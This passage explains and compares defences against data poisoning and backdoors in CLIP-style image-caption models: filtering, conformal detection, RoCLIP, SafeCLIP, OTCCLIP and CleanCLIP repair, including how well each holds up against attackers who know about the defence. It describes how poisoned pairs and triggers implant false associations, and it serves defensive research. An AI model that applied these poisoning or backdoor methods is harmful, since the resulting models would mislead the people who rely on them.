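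A target image might not look isolated. If k were 16 and the attacker had added 50 copies of the dog photograph, all 16 nearest neighbours of each copy could be other copies. Every ratio would then be about 1, and the photograph would look like part of a small, dense group. With three copies, only two of the 16 neighbours would be copies, so the detector would have a better chance of finding them. This assumes that the detector compares image embeddings across the whole dataset. Searching in small random batches would separate most of the copies.

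### The base-rate problem

Filters also flag clean pairs by mistake. Suppose a filter catches every poisoned pair and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. In a dataset of three million pairs with three poisoned ones, it would flag about 30,000 clean pairs, and the share of flagged pairs that were really poisoned would be

$$\frac{3}{3+0.01\times 3{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.01\%.$$

Only one flagged pair in 10,000 would be poisoned, so a flag would be almost worthless as evidence of an attack.

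How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged pairs. Deleting them all would remove 1% of the data, which most developers would hardly notice. Checking them by hand at five seconds each would take about 42 hours for Conceptual Captions, which is manageable. At the same false-alarm rate, CLIP's 400 million pairs would produce four million flags, which would take nearly three years of full-time work to check.

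More seriously, real filters miss some of the poison at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the cheating experiment, removing three-quarters of the poison also meant discarding nearly a sixth of the clean data.

Conformal detection is a general statistical method for choosing the threshold so that false alarms stay below a known rate. The developer first scores n pairs that are known to be clean. For a new pair with similarity s, the method then calculates

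$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\le s\}}{n+1},$$

where the count is the number of clean pairs that fit as badly as the new one, or worse. If four out of 999 clean pairs do, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The developer discards every pair with p at or below a chosen limit. With a limit of 1%, the method will discard at most 1% of clean pairs on average, as long as the new clean pairs come from the same source as the n known ones.

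This guarantee covers only false alarms, so the method may still keep a false caption that fits reasonably well. Because p cannot be smaller than 1/(n+1), a false-alarm rate of one in a million (about three clean pairs in Conceptual Captions) would require at least 999,999 pairs known to be clean, which is almost enough to train on instead.

The two caption-based filters in TraceGuard stopped every attack in the test, but the poisoned images were made by joining pictures together. The result may not carry over to the three-pair attack, which uses an ordinary photograph with a few false captions.

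### RoCLIP: borrowing captions from other images

RoCLIP, the defence by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, leaves the poisoned pairs in the data and tries to prevent the model from learning them. It keeps a pool of caption embeddings from other training examples, equal in number to 2% of the dataset, or 20,000 captions for a million pairs.

In most passes through the data, the model trains in the usual way on randomly altered images and captions. In every third pass, RoCLIP ignores each image's own caption and uses the closest caption in the pool instead:

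$$z^T_{\mathrm{nn}(j)}=\underset{p\in\mathcal{P}}{\arg\min}\;\lVert \bar z^I_j-p\rVert.$$

Here $\bar z^I_j$ is the embedding of the altered image and $\mathcal{P}$ is the pool. All embeddings have length one, so the closest caption is the one with the highest cosine similarity. The loss then uses this caption as the image's match. After each batch, its captions replace the oldest ones in the pool.

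In a matching pass, an ordinary dog photograph usually receives another caption about a dog. The caption may describe the wrong breed or garden, but the model still learns a roughly correct association. If the poisoned dog photograph is still close to other dog photographs, it also receives a caption about a dog. The matching pass then gives the target image an approximation of the true caption, which is missing from the clean data.

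With 50 false captions among a million, the pool would contain only one of them at a time on average. But it would also contain genuine captions about basketball. If the dog photograph had already moved close to those, the matching pass would pair it with one of them and strengthen the false link.

The defence therefore has to start early. In the published algorithm, matching first happens in the third pass through the data. If each target image had 50 poisoned pairs, the model would already have trained on each image 100 times by then. Matching in every second pass halves that exposure, which may be partly why this stricter setting works better.

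At its usual setting, RoCLIP reduced successful targeted attacks from 15 of 16 (93.75%) to 2 of 16 (12.5%). The 95% confidence interval for 2 of 16 runs from about 3% to 36%, so the attack's true success rate may be higher than 12.5%.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman describe RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy as on a par with CLIP's. The averages across ten datasets seem to support them, at 9.3% for RoCLIP and 10.4% for CLIP. But on ImageNet, RoCLIP scored 6.6% to CLIP's 9.6%, nearly a third lower. Linear probes did better with RoCLIP, averaging 54.7% compared with 48.8% for CLIP.

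That gain came from the random alterations. In the test with 100,000 pairs, a linear probe on CIFAR-10 scored 72.9% with the alterations alone, 60.1% with the pool alone and 67.1% with the full defence. Adding the pool to the alterations therefore lowered the score by almost six points and reduced attack success from 12.5% to zero.

No attack succeeded in that test, whether the pool held 0.2%, 2% or 20% of the dataset. Larger pools gave somewhat better accuracy, presumably because they contained a suitable caption for more images. The whole defence added only about 6% to training time.

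### SafeCLIP: postponing the suspicious pairs

*Better Safe than Sorry* introduces SafeCLIP, a later defence by the same three researchers. It avoids training on most image-caption pairs until they look trustworthy. The procedure has four steps:

1. For five passes, the model trains on images alone and on captions alone. Dogs gather with dogs and sentences about basketball gather with one another, but nothing links the dog photograph to its false captions.
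2. The model trains on all the pairs once, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This creates a weak connection between groups of images and groups of captions.
3. SafeCLIP calculates the similarity of every pair and divides the pairs into a safe set and a risky set.
4. Normal training begins. The model uses the CLIP loss on the safe pairs, but continues to train on the images and captions of the risky pairs separately. After each pass, SafeCLIP ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

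In its first step, SafeCLIP matches each image with its nearest neighbour from a random pool, which pulls a target picture of a dog towards other pictures of dogs. If it matched altered copies of the same picture instead, the many copies of a target image would form a tight group of their own. Without nearest-neighbour matching, two of 16 targeted attacks succeeded on Conceptual Captions and four of 16 on each of COCO and Visual Genome.

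The third step uses a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the similarities as coming from two overlapping bell curves, one for well-matched pairs and one for badly matched ones. For a pair with similarity s, the probability of belonging to the well-matched group is

$$p=\frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)},$$

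where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance, and the weights π are the sizes of the two groups. A pair enters the first safe set only if p is above 0.9.

Suppose, for illustration, that the two groups are equally large, with mean similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.08 each. A pair with a similarity of 0.30 then has a 96% probability of being well matched and is classed as safe. A pair with a similarity of 0.25 is classed as risky, even though its probability is 83%. SafeCLIP accepts many such mistakes to keep poisoned pairs out.

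On a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, the first safe set held only 11.4% of the data. Its poison rate was 0.000375%, compared with 0.05% in the full dataset. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 enlarged the safe set to 45% of the data and made its poison rate 17 times as high. Raising the threshold to 0.95 excluded all the poison but halved the safe set. On COCO, the higher threshold would have left the model with 0.7% of the data, or fewer than 600 pairs.

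The low-rate pass in the second step is also necessary. Without it, image and caption embeddings are barely related, so their similarities are nearly meaningless, and 12.28% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set.

With the full procedure, none of the 64 targeted attacks across the four training sets succeeded, whereas 10 to 15 of the 16 attacks on each undefended model did. If the attacks were independent, this result would put the true success rate below about 6%, but they were not fully independent because 16 targets shared each model.

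With the defence, average zero-shot accuracy across ten datasets rose from 17.6% to 18.6% when training on three million pairs, although accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 19.4% to 18.2%. Longer training also seems safe. By the end of a 64-pass run on a million pairs, the safe set had grown to 80% of the data and no attack had succeeded.

More poison made the defence less reliable. With a million pairs and a poison rate of 0.1%, one of 16 attacks succeeded. At 0.5%, the warm-up could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones. The researchers suggest that a small set of clean pairs would help in that case.

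### Why the reported cost of RoCLIP differs

*Better Safe than Sorry* also tested RoCLIP and found that it lowered average zero-shot accuracy by 9.7 points, compared with about one point in RoCLIP's own paper. Most of the difference comes from the settings.

| | RoCLIP paper, usual setting | RoCLIP paper, stricter setting | *Better Safe than Sorry* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes that use the pool | Every third | Every second | Every second |
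| Training pairs in the accuracy test | 1 million | 1 million | 3 million |
| Passes with RoCLIP | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Passes for ordinary CLIP | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Targeted attack success with RoCLIP | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10, ordinary CLIP | 34.9% | 34.9% | 48.2% |
| Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10, RoCLIP | 30.1% | 21.3% | 24.2% |

In the original paper, the stricter setting, which matches in every second pass, stopped all 16 attacks but lowered zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.6 points. The abstract reports the 12.5% attack success rate together with the accuracy of the usual setting, so a reader could miss that stopping every attack lowers accuracy much more.

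In the later comparison, ordinary CLIP also trained for twice as many passes and on three times as much data as in the original paper. This made it a better model and so raised the baseline for measuring RoCLIP's loss of accuracy. The researchers deliberately trained RoCLIP for less time, because further passes make the attacks more likely to succeed. It is therefore fair to attribute some of the lost accuracy to the defence. The researchers also had little reason to make RoCLIP look bad, since they had designed it.

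RoCLIP's stricter setting has one advantage over SafeCLIP, which is that it tolerates much more poison. In the original paper, no attack succeeded at a poison rate of 0.5%, and two of 16 did at 1%. (The accuracy figures are identical at every poison rate, which separate models would hardly produce, so the researchers probably measured accuracy only once.)

### OTCCLIP: matching parts of images with words

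RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both reduce an image to a single embedding before comparing it with a caption. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* that this loses details that could reveal a false pair. Their defence, OTCCLIP, uses the same kind of caption pool as RoCLIP but compares regions of the image with individual words or pieces of words.

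It does so with optimal transport, a method originally concerned with moving goods from several sources to several destinations at the lowest total cost. The image regions are the sources and the words are the destinations. If $S_{uv}$ is the similarity between region u and word v, the cost of matching them is $C_{uv}=1-S_{uv}$, and the total is

$$M=\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}C_{uv}.$$

The table T says how much of each region goes to each word. It has to use up every region and fill every word, so a caption can't get a good score by matching only part of the image. (The real calculation adds a term that makes it faster and slightly less exact.)

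Take an image with two regions, a dog and a lawn, and assume that each counts for half. These similarities are invented:

| | "dog" | "basketball" | "lawn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog region | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lawn region | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

For the caption "dog, lawn", the optimal plan matches the dog with "dog" and the lawn with "lawn". The total distance is half of 0.1 plus half of 0.2, or 0.15. For "basketball, lawn", the lawn still fits well, but some region must be matched with "basketball", so the smallest total distance is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.2, or 0.55. The first caption is therefore a much better match, even though both mention the lawn.

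In every second pass, OTCCLIP gives each image the caption in the pool that is closest to it by optimal transport distance. It also adds two terms to the loss, one that aligns image regions with words and one that preserves the relationships within each image and within each caption. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues replaced optimal transport with ordinary matching and kept the rest, two of 16 targeted attacks succeeded instead of none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

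They also tested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, and both defences did worse than in *Better Safe than Sorry*. The table gives the number of successful attacks, assuming that Zhang, Gao and colleagues also used 16 targets, which fits their percentages.

| Source of the test | Defence | Conceptual Captions, 1 million | COCO | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Safe than Sorry* | None | 15 | 10 | 10 |
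| | RoCLIP | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| | SafeCLIP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | None | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| | RoCLIP | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| | SafeCLIP | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| | OTCCLIP | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Attacks on SafeCLIP succeeded six times in 48, compared with none in its own paper, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The gap for RoCLIP is far larger. The most likely explanation is the amount of poison. Zhang, Gao and colleagues give the targeted poison rate as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another, and SafeCLIP's developers found that it stopped working properly at 0.5%.

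If the poisoning rate was 0.5%, OTCCLIP passed a harder test than SafeCLIP did in its original experiments. But the nine successful attacks on RoCLIP are then hard to explain, because its own paper reports none at that rate with the same matching frequency. If the rate was 0.05%, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both performed worse than their developers had found, and the comparison may reflect how Zhang, Gao and colleagues ran them more than how well they work. Either way, the difference between OTCCLIP and SafeCLIP is small. One attack in 48 succeeded against OTCCLIP and six in 48 against SafeCLIP, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

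The accuracy comparison is weaker still. Zhang, Gao and colleagues report average zero-shot accuracy of 13.1% for OTCCLIP, 11.7% for SafeCLIP, 10.4% for ordinary CLIP and 9.3% for RoCLIP. The figures for ordinary CLIP and RoCLIP are identical to those in the RoCLIP paper, so they presumably come from there. Those models trained for 24 passes, while OTCCLIP trained for 32. The RoCLIP accuracy also comes from a model on which two attacks succeeded, but the success rate printed for RoCLIP is nine of 16, so no single model produced both figures.

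OTCCLIP takes just over two hours per pass, compared with 83 minutes for RoCLIP. Zhang, Gao and colleagues measured SafeCLIP at more than four hours per pass. But *Better Safe than Sorry* reports that a SafeCLIP pass takes about as long as an ordinary one and that the whole defence adds about 30% to training time, so SafeCLIP's running time seems to depend a good deal on the implementation.

### Attackers who know about the defence

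A defence that stops a standard attack may fail against an attacker who has planned for it, but testing of this has been limited. For SafeCLIP, the researchers placed triggers on correctly captioned images to exploit the stage that trains on images alone, and none of these attacks succeeded. They argued that the defence would also catch the blended images used against semi-supervised models, but did not test this. Zhang, Gao and colleagues optimised a trigger so that poisoned images would seem closer to their false captions, and no attack succeeded.

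Both experiments used triggers, so they tested backdoors. Against targeted poisoning, RoCLIP remained effective when the chosen label resembled the true class, but the better-fitting captions in ToxicTextCLIP removed most of its protection. SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP have no comparable published result, so the attack success rates of zero against them have been shown only for captions that the researchers found by searching for a class name.

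The experiments on all three defences also used at most three million pairs. SafeCLIP's first safe set grew from 6.3% of the data at 100,000 pairs to 17.8% at three million, which suggests the method gets more efficient with scale. But nobody seems to have tested these defences on a dataset close to the size of CLIP's.

### Repairing a finished model

Some developers download a trained model and have no chance to protect its training. *CleanCLIP* describes a repair for this situation. It fine-tunes the model on clean image-caption pairs with the loss

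$$a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}}.$$

The first part is the ordinary CLIP loss. The second compares each image and each caption with an altered copy of itself, so it trains both encoders without linking them. The weights a and b, both 1 by default, balance the two parts.

The researchers tested the repair on models that had trained on three million pairs, 1,500 of which carried a trigger and a false caption about bananas. They used 100,000 clean pairs for the repair and compared it with simpler kinds of fine-tuning. These are the results for a patch trigger:

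| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on ImageNet | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.06% | 99.94% |
| Clean pairs, CLIP loss only | 18.49% | 99.80% |
| Clean pairs, separate image and caption losses only | 13.05% | 0.90% |
| Clean pairs, both losses (CleanCLIP) | 18.10% | 10.46% |
| 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs | 40.86% | 0% |

Ordinary training on clean pairs did almost nothing to remove the backdoor, because the clean images don't contain the trigger patch and so can't contradict its link to bananas. Training with only the separate losses removed the backdoor but damaged the connection between images and text, which zero-shot classification needs. Using both kinds of loss kept most of the accuracy and removed most of the backdoor.

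The amount of clean data also matters. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch backdoor still succeeded 53% of the time. In a more realistic test, the researchers planted a backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it, then repaired the model with 250,000 clean pairs. The backdoor's success rate fell from 94.6% to 17%, and the model's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

A backdoor makes the encoder's output depend mostly on the patch rather than the rest of the image. In an unpoisoned model, the embeddings of an image and its triggered copy have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the poisoned model it was about 0.2, and the repair raised it to about 0.7. The separate image loss probably does this by training the encoder to rely on content that survives cropping and colour changes. A small patch often doesn't survive them, so it loses influence across all images.

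A targeted attack ties a false label to one whole photograph, so there is no patch for the encoder to ignore. That would explain why, in ToxicTextCLIP, about five in six successful targeted attacks still worked after CleanCLIP was applied, though CleanCLIP had cut the patch backdoor's success by about nine-tenths.

Using the same loss from the start of training seems to help more. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman trained this way on 100,000 pairs, with the poison still in the data. The success rate of targeted poisoning fell from 75% to 25%, while that of a backdoor stayed at 49%. The loss uses randomly altered images and captions, which weakens targeted poisoning on its own, so the separate losses may not have caused the drop.

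Clean data for repairing a model by fine-tuning is easier to find when the attack is small. An unchecked random sample of 100,000 pairs from three million would have a 90% chance of containing none of three poisoned pairs. With 1,500 backdoored pairs, the same sample would contain about 50. However, this kind of fine-tuning removes the small attack least reliably.

Fine-tuning on labelled photographs might do better. It cut the success rate of all four backdoors in *CleanCLIP* to 0.17% or less, even with only 5,000 photographs. The researchers think the encoder forgot much of what it had learned. Such forgetting could also erase a memorised photograph, but they tested fine-tuning only on backdoors. Fine-tuning also ties the model to a fixed list of classes, so it doesn't suit users who want zero-shot classification.
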